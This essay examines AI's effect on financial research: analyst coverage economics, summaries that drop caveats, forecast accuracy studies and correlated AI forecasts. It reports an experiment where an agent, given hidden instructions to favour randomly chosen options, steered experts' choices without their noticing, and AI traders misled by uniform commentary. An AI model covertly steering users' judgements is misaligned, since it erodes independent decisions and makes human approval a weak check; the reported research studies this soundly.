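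Automated coverage, meaning research that software writes and publishes without an analyst, is still mostly a promise. eFinancialCareers' *How is AI changing careers in financial research?* names AIBNKO, Hudson Labs and Samaya AI as companies that already mass-produce research. AIBNKO says it can cover an unlimited number of companies with no human involvement. Banks are legally responsible for the research they publish, so they will probably keep a person to approve each note, which limits how much they can automate.

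According to Substantive Research, 70% of large asset managers expect AI-generated "maintenance" research to become the standard, and expect to increasingly reserve payment for access to the best analysts. Among managers with more than $150 billion in assets, 80% expect their budgets to rise only slightly but to shift towards experienced analysts with distinctive views. These forecasts come from buyers, who gain if brokers come to believe that routine work is worth nothing.

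Automated coverage could do the most good for companies that no analyst follows, which were more than half of the AIM companies that Fu and colleagues studied. A machine-written report on one of these companies would not replace an analyst, and it might save an investor a day of reading filings. But if data companies accepted machine forecasts, measured coverage of small companies could reach record levels while fewer people visited their factories.

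### How the two shocks compare

A fund manager's licensed model and a public AI answer affect experts in different ways, so the table treats them separately.

| | Unbundling from 2018 | AI inside an asset manager | Public AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to revenue | Managers in the FCA's review cut budgets by 20% to 30% | Budgets are flat; brokers and managers disagree about the price of AI feeds | Overviews cut clicks by about 38% where they appear; the effect on subscriptions is unknown |
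| Who sees the price | The manager, who usually pays from its own profits | The manager and the broker, when they negotiate a licence | Nobody, since the reader pays nothing and does not see the publisher's loss |
| Which work producers drop | Coverage of larger companies in most studies, and weaker forecasters' coverage | Probably routine updates | Unknown |
| Where experts go | Some of the best moved to the buy-side | Mid-level analysts left; their destinations are unknown | Unknown |
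| What replaces them | Managers' own research and companies' guidance | AI-written updates, and conversations with senior analysts | AI answers that depend on the remaining originals |

After 2018, fund managers could weigh the cost of research against its value to them, which gave them a reason to keep the best analysts. People who read a public AI summary weigh it only against a few minutes of reading time, without considering the cost of research such as a factory visit. Public summaries could therefore remove income from good and bad work alike.

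The in-house analysts that managers hired after 2018 did not depend on the broker's report, and neither did companies' guidance, but an AI answer about the pump maker's order book depends on someone having reported it. If that person stops, the answer gets worse or falls back on the company's own statements, and the reader may not notice.

Asset managers who use AI under licence are in a position much closer to that of managers in 2018. They can see the price and know which analysts they value, so the European results are a reasonable guide to them. However, managers in 2018 could replace the research they gave up only by hiring people. AI now gives them a cheap alternative, so a given fall in spending could cause a larger fall in the number of analysts.

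European economists studying MiFID II also had a date on which the rule took effect and an unaffected group of companies across the Atlantic for comparison. AI has spread gradually and in both places at once, so estimates of its effect on analysts are unlikely to be as convincing.

### Does original work lose more?

Most of the evidence from 2018 suggests that weaker forecasters were more likely to lose coverage. By contrast, Dai and colleagues describe a market in which AI discourages original work more than conventional work. They call this the originality penalty.

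Their model concerns human work that an AI company buys to train its models. Each person who creates content produces an estimate of the truth:

s = X + ε + βη

Here:

- X is the right answer, such as what the pump maker is really worth;
- ε is the person's own error, which shrinks with effort;
- η is an error that many people share, for instance because they all rely on the company's guidance; and
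- β is the extent to which this person shares it.

An analyst's β is near zero if her work is original and high if it is conventional, in which case it largely repeats the mistakes in everyone else's. The AI company combines all the analysts' estimates into one and earns more when that estimate is more precise. It is the only buyer and sets the price for each analyst's effort.

Suppose that every hour an original analyst works is worth €100 to the AI company, and that her first hour costs her €1, her second €2, and so on. The ideal amount of work is 100 hours, because each hour up to that point is worth at least as much as it costs. But the company pays one rate for all her hours. At €100 she would work 100 hours and the company would earn nothing. At €60 she would work 60 hours and the company would earn €40 on each, or €2,400. At €50 she would work 50 hours and the company would earn €2,500,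 the most it can get. The company therefore pays her €50 an hour, and she does half the ideal amount of work.

The company also holds down the pay of conventional analysts, but less severely relative to the ideal. Their estimates overlap, so the ideal amount of work from them is already small. If they do even less, each remaining hour becomes more valuable, which gives the company a reason to stop cutting their pay. In a market with very many identical conventional analysts, they do about 79% of the ideal amount of work.

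The penalty measures how far each group falls short of the ideal. It does not mean that the AI company pays original analysts less than conventional ones, or that original analysts lose more income when AI arrives. An original analyst may still work longer and earn more than a conventional one. The penalty also does not describe readers who choose a summary over an article.

A second part of the model is closer to a forecast. As AI improves, conventional creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike and each additional piece is worth less. If the company cannot tell which creators are original, it pays everyone the same low price, and the original ones leave for better-paid work. The AI then cannot improve beyond a certain point, however much conventional content the company buys. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. For illustration, if every constant in the formula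 for the limit is set to 1, precision stops at about 0.62, compared with 1 if creators did not rely on AI.

Broker research doesn't meet two of the conditions. Brokers sell to many fund managers, not to a single buyer, and fund managers can tell, or think they can tell, original analysts from conventional ones. Substantive Research has begun selling rankings to help them do so. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the buyer could pay them separately. Large managers say they plan to spend more on distinctive analysts and less on routine updates, which would continue the cuts of 2018.

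The open web fits the model better. A few AI companies deal with a very large number of publishers, many of which cannot negotiate, and readers seldom know who first reported a fact. The pruning could well reverse there, because a website that rewrites other people's findings has low costs and can survive on less traffic than one that pays for factory visits. Agarwal and Sen found that clicks on the top-ranked search result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an AI overview appeared above it. But the top-ranked result is not necessarily the original source, and they did not sort websites by who had done the reporting. A study that did so would most directly test whether AI summaries penalise originality.

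Most analysts do both conventional and original work, and the conventional work helps to pay for the original. Suppose that clients pay the pump analyst's employer, a broker, €360,000 a year, and that €120,000 of this is in effect for routine updates. AI then makes those updates worthless to clients. The broker saves only €40,000 of its €300,000 costs by dropping them, because the analyst still has to know the industry. That leaves €240,000 of income and €260,000 of costs, so the broker stops covering the company, and the factory visits end even though clients still want the original work.

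The broker could avoid this by charging more for the analyst's time. Carrodus says that direct access to analysts is "even more crucial now than ever before", and the large managers in his firm's research seem willing to pay for it. If so, the best analysts' incomes may hold up well. But they would earn that money in private conversations, which newspapers cannot quote or AI summarise for the public.

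## What happens to judgement when readers and analysts rely on AI

Even if AI did not reduce experts' income, it could change the quality of the judgements that investors and the public rely on. A fund manager who reads only a summary of the pump report misses what the summary leaves out. An analyst who writes the report with an AI tool has all the material, but she may let the tool make choices she used to make herself. The evidence about analysts is stronger, because the main test of financial summaries used language models in place of human readers.

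### What a summary leaves out

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied The Washington Post's readers, tested in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* whether a summary leads to the same investment view as the original document. They used 297 transcripts of earnings calls and the sections of 300 quarterly filings in which managers explain the results, all from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. A language model condensed each document into a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Another model then read either the summary or the full text and gave a verdict of bearish, neutral or bullish, roughly "sell", "hold" or "buy".

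Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so some verdicts would change even without a summary. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the judging models read the full text several times. Two readings of the same text gave the same verdict about 90% of the time. To reduce this randomness, the figures below average three readings of each text. They also average the results from two judging models.

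| What the judging model read | Changed verdicts, filings | Changed verdicts, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary from a prompt that asks for caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

A plain summary changed the verdict more than four times as often as rereading did. Asking for caveats clearly helped with filings, but on earnings calls the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the most careful method, about one verdict in five changed. In a smaller test, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points still changed verdicts more often than rereading did.

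Many of the changes were probably modest. The judging models gave a probability for each verdict, and on filings a plain summary shifted an average of 15 percentage points between verdicts, compared with 5 for rereading. If the pump maker's full filing looks 50% bullish, 40% neutral and 10% bearish, a summary that moves 15 points from bullish to neutral changes the verdict, even though the two readings are close.

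The verdict from the full text may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues mostly measured agreement with the original, but they also ran one test against actual share returns, using a commercial forecasting product. The product's ranking of companies by next-quarter returns was about an eighth less accurate with plain summaries than with the full documents, and 8% more accurate with checked summaries. The test covered three quarters and at most 100 companies, so luck could account for either difference.

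### Caveats go first

Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each document into headline results, context that helps to interpret them, and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. If the pump maker's sales rose by 5% because a customer moved an order from July to June, the summary would probably keep the 5% and leave out the moved order. In one real case, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said on a call that the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, was fluid and not yet quantifiable. Two AI summaries of the call treated this statement differently.

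The researchers tested how much the missing context mattered by restoring it to summaries that had changed the verdict. For filings, this brought back the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts did so in 16% to 19%, so the missing context itself seems to account for about a fifth of the changed verdicts. The difference was smaller for earnings calls (33% against 19% to 27%), whose summaries had kept more of their context. Most of the changes therefore had other causes, such as which headline facts the model selected and how it balanced them.

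The verdict also depended on which model wrote the summary. When four models summarised the same document, any two summaries led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time. Some models tended to make companies look better and others worse, so an investor's view of the pump maker could depend partly on which model her employer had licensed. For forecasting, though, whether different models make the same mistakes matters more.

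Two differences limit how far these results apply to broker research. A broker's report opens with a recommendation, which even a poor summary would probably keep, while a company filing has none. A summary of the pump report is more likely to keep "buy" and €24 than the analyst's explanation that her 5% depends on one large customer. The reader would then have the right conclusion for now but couldn't tell when it stopped being right. Human readers also differ from the models that stood in for them. An investor who knows the company might fill in a missing caveat from memory, and one in a hurry might skip the caveat in the full text.

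Research on other subjects has found similar losses. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific papers often leave out details that limit a result's scope and so overstate how widely it applies. For example, a drug that helped adults under 65 for 12 weeks can be described simply as effective. Valeria Pastorino and Nafise Sadat Moosavi found in 2026 that AI summaries of news stories slant them through what they emphasise and omit. Another 2026 study, by Favour Yahdii Aghaebe and colleagues, found that when sources disagree, models may play down the disagreement and suppress the minority view.

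That last habit could be costly in finance. If a fund manager's model summarises fifteen reports on the pump maker, and fourteen of them repeat the company's guidance, the one analyst who visited the factory and disagrees holds the minority view.

Checking facts does not catch these problems, because a manager could compare every sentence of such a summary with its source and find nothing false. People do seem to respond to such differences in presentation. In 2025, Abeer Alessa and colleagues found that AI-written content could shift what people decide to buy. None of this research measures how often a summary has led a fund manager to make a worse investment, which is harder to observe.

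### Richer reports, worse forecasts

AI might do less damage to analysts' judgement than to readers', since analysts read originals for a living. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) examined American sell-side research before and after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform called Mercury on 14 December 2023. Mercury uses FactSet's databases to answer questions in ordinary language, and it also draws charts and assembles presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

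The researchers collected 162,862 reports published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept reports that they could match to a new earnings forecast and that came from analyst teams that had published both before and after the launch. Because a report can cover several companies, they counted each report-company pair separately. This left 46,853 pairs, covering 2,443 companies and 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers.

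Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet as a source, but not whether the analyst had used Mercury. Their difference-in-differences estimates compare reports that cite FactSet with reports that do not, adjusting for the analyst, broker, company and date. The estimates therefore describe how reports that relied on FactSet changed after it added AI. Some analysts who cited FactSet may never have used Mercury, and some in the comparison group were probably using ChatGPT.

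Xue and colleagues argue that both kinds of misclassification make their estimates too small. This is true if the errors are unrelated to the quality of the reports, but the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the reports in that group after the launch were not the same kind of reports as before. Analysts who turned to FactSet because they were short of time, for example, might have become less accurate anyway. Three checks make this less likely:

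- The analysts who cited FactSet after the launch had mostly similar characteristics to those who had cited it before, although more of them came from small brokers and large teams.
- The results were similar when the researchers classified whole analysts or brokers by whether they ever cited FactSet and excluded those that switched.
- Reports that cited the rival data companies Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no comparable change.

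The researchers had a language model count the distinct sources, topics and methods in each report. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more analytical methods. Sources for charts increased the most, by 29%. Analysts also worked faster. Their reports were 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's results, where the average likelihood was 29%.

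A count of sources does not measure how much original analysis a report contains. By that count, a pump report with ten more charts and no factory visit would score as richer. Accuracy is a better test, and the reports became less accurate.

Xue and colleagues score each forecast against those of other analysts who covered the same company in the previous 90 days. The score is the median error of those analysts minus the forecaster's own error, divided by the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they vary. If the median analyst misses the pump maker's earnings per share by 6 cents, our analyst misses by 5 cents, and the standard deviation is 4 cents, her score is (6 − 5)/4 = 0.25. After the launch, the score for reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to other reports. In this example, that would mean missing by about 5.6 cents instead of 5.

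The loss is small in cents but large compared with the advantage a new forecast usually has. The fall is more than a third of the average score in the sample, which was 0.435. Investors also seemed less interested in these reports, as the extra trading that followed them fell by 21% of the average.

### Which analysts lost accuracy

The average conceals large differences between analysts. Xue and colleagues split the sample in three ways according to how busy the analysts were likely to be:

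| How the researchers split the sample | Change in score, busier analysts | Change in score, less busy analysts | One-tailed p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies followed: many or few | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.029 |
| Team: small or large | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| Forecasts revised that day: for several companies or one | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.092 |

The busier analysts became less accurate in every comparison, while the changes among the others were too small to distinguish from zero. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI makes information easier to obtain but not easier to weigh. An analyst who used to consider the pump maker's order book and the price of steel might now also have to consider exchange rates, a competitor's new factory and six more charts in the same afternoon.

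It is less certain that the busier analysts lost more than the others. The three p-values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the direction that the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would double them to about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.18, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. All three comparisons agree, which is reassuring, but the three measures of busyness probably overlap.

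The researchers also tested whether extra material could cause mistakes by adding conflicting signals about earnings. Reports citing FactSet contained slightly more conflicting signals after the launch, and reports with more of them had less accurate forecasts. The launch raised the measure of conflict by 0.016, and a one-unit rise in that measure goes with a fall of 0.256 in the accuracy score. Conflicting signals can therefore explain a loss of only about 0.004, out of a total of 0.157. If overload is the cause, most of its effect must come from something else, such as having less time to check each item.

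Xue and colleagues also tested whether Mercury gave analysts worse information. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the signals in each report, the company's financial history and recent consensus forecasts. It was slightly more accurate than the analysts, with a typical error of 1.85 against 2.14. In the same tests, the analysts' accuracy fell for reports that cited FactSet after the launch, but the model's did not. The model's accuracy did not fall for the busy analysts' reports either. The researchers take this as evidence that the information was as good as before and that the analysts struggled to process it.

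The comparison has two weaknesses. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the random forest may have learned from later years when it predicted earlier ones, which no analyst can do. It also had the consensus and the previous year's earnings, so it could have predicted well while largely ignoring what was new in the reports. If so, its steady performance would show little about the quality of the new material. A separate test gives more persuasive evidence of that quality, because the positive and negative signals in reports that cited FactSet predicted the following year's earnings as well after the launch as before it. The researchers also found no increase in repetition, no decline in readability and no greater loss of accuracy in reports that came out quickly.

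The study gives good evidence that AI tools can make reports look more thorough while their forecasts get worse. This matters to anyone who judges research by its appearance. When every report has more charts, topics and methods, fund managers may find it harder to recognise the distinctive analysis they pay for.

### When analysts lost ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT provides evidence in the other direction. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority found that OpenAI had collected and processed personal data illegally. ChatGPT was inaccessible in Italy from 31 March to 28 April (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). The authority's reasons had nothing to do with finance, so the ban is a useful test of what happens when analysts suddenly lose an AI tool.

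Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts, and accuracy fell. The harm was greater among analysts whose earlier reports resembled AI-written text and among those with a technical background. These analysts were the most likely to have been using ChatGPT, which makes it more plausible that the ban was responsible.

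Share prices also moved more when companies announced their results, which suggests that investors had worked out less beforehand, and bid-ask spreads widened. In an early version of the study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues found that spreads widened most at companies with few analysts, few institutional investors and few foreign investors. This is some of the best evidence that AI helps most where there is little human analysis to replace, as on AIM.

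Xue and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the tools did different jobs. Analysts used ChatGPT in 2023 mainly for routine work such as condensing text, which left them more time to think. Mercury gave them more material to consider. On this view, AI improves forecasts when it reduces an analyst's reading and harms them when it adds reading she has no time for.

This is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. The Italian ban lasted four weeks and interrupted people who had already organised their work around the tool. The disruption could have worsened their forecasts even if the tool had never made them better than they were before they adopted it. The American study followed analysts for ten months after a new tool arrived, so it shows more of how people adapt. Nobody seems to have given the same analysts both kinds of tool and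 compared their forecasts.

Analysts value AI for reasons other than accuracy. Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Margaret Christ and colleagues in which only 9% of professional analysts said that AI improved their forecasts, and 55% worried about accuracy or bias.

### Following an agent's choices

Overload cannot explain every change in judgement, because someone with plenty of time and a manageable amount of material may still accept whatever an AI tool proposes. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment by the company, which makes the AI model Claude, to measure how often experts do this when there is no single right answer.

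Fifty professionals with experience of estimating cause and effect from data worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each participant had to estimate how much a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service improved its members' productivity, and recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% to justify continuing.

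Five decisions had two defensible answers each:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to use difference-in-differences or to adjust for the farms' existing differences;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those that had enrolled in the service;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more; and
- whether to recommend extending the service or ending it.

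For each participant and each decision, the researchers effectively flipped a coin to decide which answer the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), instructions hidden from the participants told the agent to favour that answer, but also to remain honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

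*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's paper on the experiment, reports that participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, when about 50% would have been expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

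The agent influenced the final recommendation less directly. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this estimate could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent's positions on the four earlier analytical decisions, each set by a coin flip, had more effect. Someone who knew only those positions would have predicted the recommendation correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, meaning they did not plan it in advance.

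The pump maker shows how technical choices can settle a recommendation. Its shares trade at €20. An analyst can value them on next year's forecast earnings of €1.50 or on last year's earnings, say €1.42. She can compare the company with a group of competitors whose shares trade at 16 times earnings or with a group at 14 times. All these choices are defensible, and they give four values:

| | 16 times earnings | 14 times earnings |
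|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings of €1.50 | €24.00 | €21.00 |
| Last year's earnings of €1.42 | €22.72 | €19.88 |

The same company is a clear "buy" in one corner of the table and fairly priced in the opposite one. If an AI agent proposes both choices and the analyst accepts them, she has let it decide the recommendation, even if she writes "buy" herself. Nobody who checks her arithmetic will find a mistake. The main worry in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the experiment, is similarly that an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered.

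### Whose judgement was it?

Asking participants about the agent's influence would have revealed little of it. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

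Outside information could sway expert judgement long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The listing price influenced the valuations of the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as it influenced those of students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

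Experience, education, self-rated expertise and low trust in AI did not reliably protect participants in Anthropic's experiment either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report published on a Chinese technology site. But the experiment had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between, say, novices and veterans.

Both options were defensible, and a person with no strong preference can reasonably accept a well-argued suggestion, as she might from a colleague, so the 86% figure is not an error rate. The participants also had an hour to work for a fictional client, and their careers were not at stake. An analyst whose bonus depends on her forecast for the pump maker would probably argue more. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for one side, so it may have been more persistent than an ordinary assistant.

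The central result is still hard to dismiss. The researchers assigned the agent's positions at random, so the participants' own preferences cannot explain why they agreed with it so often. The effect was also very large, with a given option 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which is a flaw, but an effect this size is unlikely to depend on small decisions about the analysis. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result about its own product.

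Data on everyday use seem far less worrying. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and looked for those with the potential to distort what users believe, value or do. Roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

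These figures do not contradict the experiment, because the two measure different things. The conversation data come mostly from everyday requests, many of which need no judgement, and they identify harmful cases. An analyst who accepts an agent's suggestion to use 14 times earnings would look like a satisfied user in those data. Only random assignment, which those data lack, can show that she would have chosen 16 if the agent had suggested it.

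The result matters for banks and others that rely on human approval as a safeguard. If someone who approves AI-written notes accepts most of the software's choices and later describes them as her own, her approval is good evidence that a note contains no obvious errors but weak evidence that she considered the question independently. Asking approvers how much they relied on AI would not help much, judging by how few participants mentioned it.

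Turner suggests that analysts tell their AI assistants to state each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. IT之家 reports a similar proposal from Anthropic's researchers, that an agent could present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask the user for her view before giving its own. Asking first is probably not enough by itself, because participants readily abandoned positions they had already taken. Presenting both sides seems more promising, because participants heard arguments for only one side.

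### What analysts do with the time they save

The gain in speed has the broadest support of the effects these studies measure. American analysts published sooner after Mercury arrived, and analysts in Italy published less when they lost ChatGPT. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's data, people who worked with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for those without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses with AI and 55% of those without. IT之家 does not say whether the researchers assigned people to work without AI at random, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people, but the gap in flaws is so wide that AI probably explains part of it.

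The evidence on deference comes from one experiment with one model, but the experiment was randomised and the effect was very large. The evidence on overload is weaker because it depends on citations of FactSet and on differences between groups that only just pass a lenient test. All three effects can occur together. An agent may remove coding errors from a valuation of the pump maker, finish it 25 minutes sooner and choose the comparison companies. A supervisor who reviews the work will see fewer errors and have less reason to ask about the comparison companies.

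Whether the time saved improves research depends on how the broker uses it. The average analyst team in the American sample followed about 22 companies. If a tool saved 25 minutes on each, the team would gain about nine hours every time the companies reported. It could spend that time visiting the pump maker's factory, which no language model can do. But the broker might assign the team five more companies, especially if it had just cut its mid-level staff. The team would then be like the busier analysts in Xue and colleagues' sample, whose reports became richer while their forecasts got worse.

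## Why shared errors matter for forecasting

Averaging forecasts works because mistakes partly cancel. If one analyst overestimates a company's sales and another underestimates them, the consensus can be closer than either forecast. Averaging does not cancel correlated errors, which several forecasters share. AI could increase these errors if analysts all consult the same model, or if they use different models that draw on the same few sources.

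### What one more forecaster is worth

Suppose N analysts forecast the pump maker's earnings. Each analyst's error (the forecast minus the actual figure) averages zero in the long run and has variance σ². The errors of any two analysts have correlation ρ. The error of the consensus is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

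[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²

The term σ²(1 − ρ)/N shrinks as more analysts join, but ρσ² stays the same however many there are. With σ² = 1, the variance of the consensus error is:

| | Company with nine analysts | Company with two analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, ρ = 0.2 | 0.289 | 0.600 |
| One analyst leaves, ρ = 0.2 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Nobody leaves, but ρ rises to 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.700 |

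For the company with nine analysts, a common source of error does far more damage than losing an analyst. Losing one, about what the average company on London's Main Market lost after 2018, raises the typical error of the consensus by 2%. Doubling ρ, the correlation between analysts' errors, raises it by 27%, which leaves nine analysts no more accurate than three were before. For the company with two analysts, losing one does more damage, because nobody is left to offset the other's mistakes. Many companies on AIM have one analyst or none, so the number of forecasters still matters a great deal there.

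The example assumes that all analysts are equally accurate, that their errors are all equally correlated, and that they have no common bias. Averaging doesn't remove a common bias, such as equal overoptimism, and the formula leaves it out. The rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured how much AI has changed the correlation among analysts. The example also keeps σ² fixed. Reducing each analyst's typical error by about 2% would make up for the lost analyst, and reducing it by about 21% would make up for the doubled correlation. The European analysts' average miss fell by about 4% after 2018 (from 24% to 23%).

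The consensus can become more accurate even as ρ rises. Analysts share some errors because nobody could have foreseen the event, such as a factory fire. Suppose these shared errors account for 0.2 of the variance in each analyst's error, and the analyst's own mistakes account for 0.8. If AI halves the variance from the analysts' own mistakes, ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.33, but the error variance of a nine-analyst consensus falls from 0.289 to 0.244. AI does harm when it adds mistakes that all the analysts share.

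AI could make analysts' errors more alike if analysts defer to it. In Anthropic's experiment, professionals sided with the AI agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. If every analyst got the same recommended comparison companies from one widely used model, and each followed the recommendation 86% of the time, any two analysts would make the same choice about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

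### AI traders in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how alike AI traders are after setting aside their response to a share's true value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, buying because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards its value. Buying more because the price has been rising doesn't do this, and the effect doesn't cancel out if every model does it.

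The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap between price and value explained, and compared the remainders. Across the 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models scored better on general tests of ability. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

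Buying AI from several providers gives less protection against shared errors than one might hope. The statistical evidence linking shared errors to model ability is weaker than it looks, though, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. The study's strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

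Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value was 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. AI traders, all using the same model, took part alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, and the price moved in proportion to the net orders per trader. The larger the share of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between the two was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded on it more aggressively, so Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, corrected the price least.

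It is not surprising that the AI traders helped, since the simulation gave them a noisy estimate of the true value and almost anyone who followed it would have helped. In another test, the researchers also gave every trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed, all three models still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one, the AI traders made prices less accurate, and adding more of them increased the error. With only AI traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

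The value has jumped to 120 and the price is still near 100, so a trader should buy. A trader who cuts the estimate by 25% gets 90 and sells instead. Under the misleading commentary, 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini. Under the mixed commentary, the figure was 100% for all three.

This situation is contrived, because real commentary is rarely unanimous and doesn't tell readers to ignore their own valuation. The researchers ran each setting only three times (five in the earlier test), and the market had no well-informed humans to profit by buying what the AI traders were dumping. The result is best read as a demonstration of what can happen rather than an estimate of how often it will.

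The mechanism carries over to summaries because it arose from what the traders read. Ross and colleagues divide the variance into a part shared by users of the same model family, a part everyone shares because they have the same information, and a part unique to each trader. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The errors of two analysts then have a correlation of 0.4 if they use the same model and 0.2 if they use models from different families. If the analyst who visited the pump maker's factory stops publishing and everyone falls back on the company's own guidance, the part due to shared information might grow to 0.4. Then the correlation can't fall below 0.4, however many AI providers the analysts use.

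### How alike are AI forecasts?

Outside the laboratory, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed shares, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Of the 189 times all three made a call on the same share, at least 95% were unanimous "buys", whether the market had recently risen or fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which by the formula above makes the three models worth about 1.03 independent ones. Over the following month, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one model alone (60.1%). A majority of three equally accurate but independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

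The 0.96 probably overstates how alike the models are. If three models all say "buy", they are bound to be right or wrong together. Zhang also doesn't count a "hold" as a call, so the 189 occasions leave out days when one model said "buy" and another said "hold". Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were "sells", compared with 1.8% of Claude's, a larger difference than the unanimous votes suggest. DeepSeek's dissent may have been informative, because when it made more "sell" calls, the Nasdaq-100 index tended to do worse over the following month. That result is borderline, and the record covers only one author's trading system and one sharp sell-off.

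Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes the forecasting platform Metaculus had already settled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation at 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd.

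The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because forecasts of yes-or-no events produce correlated errors almost automatically. Two strangers who answer 50% to every question make identical errors, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither influenced the other.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company Mantic, avoid this problem in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* by comparing the probabilities themselves. They tested five models on 113 questions, and most of the leading models gave similar probabilities. They then tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used four models. Removing Grok 4, which ranked only third when forecasting alone, lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing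 GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could replace the other. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

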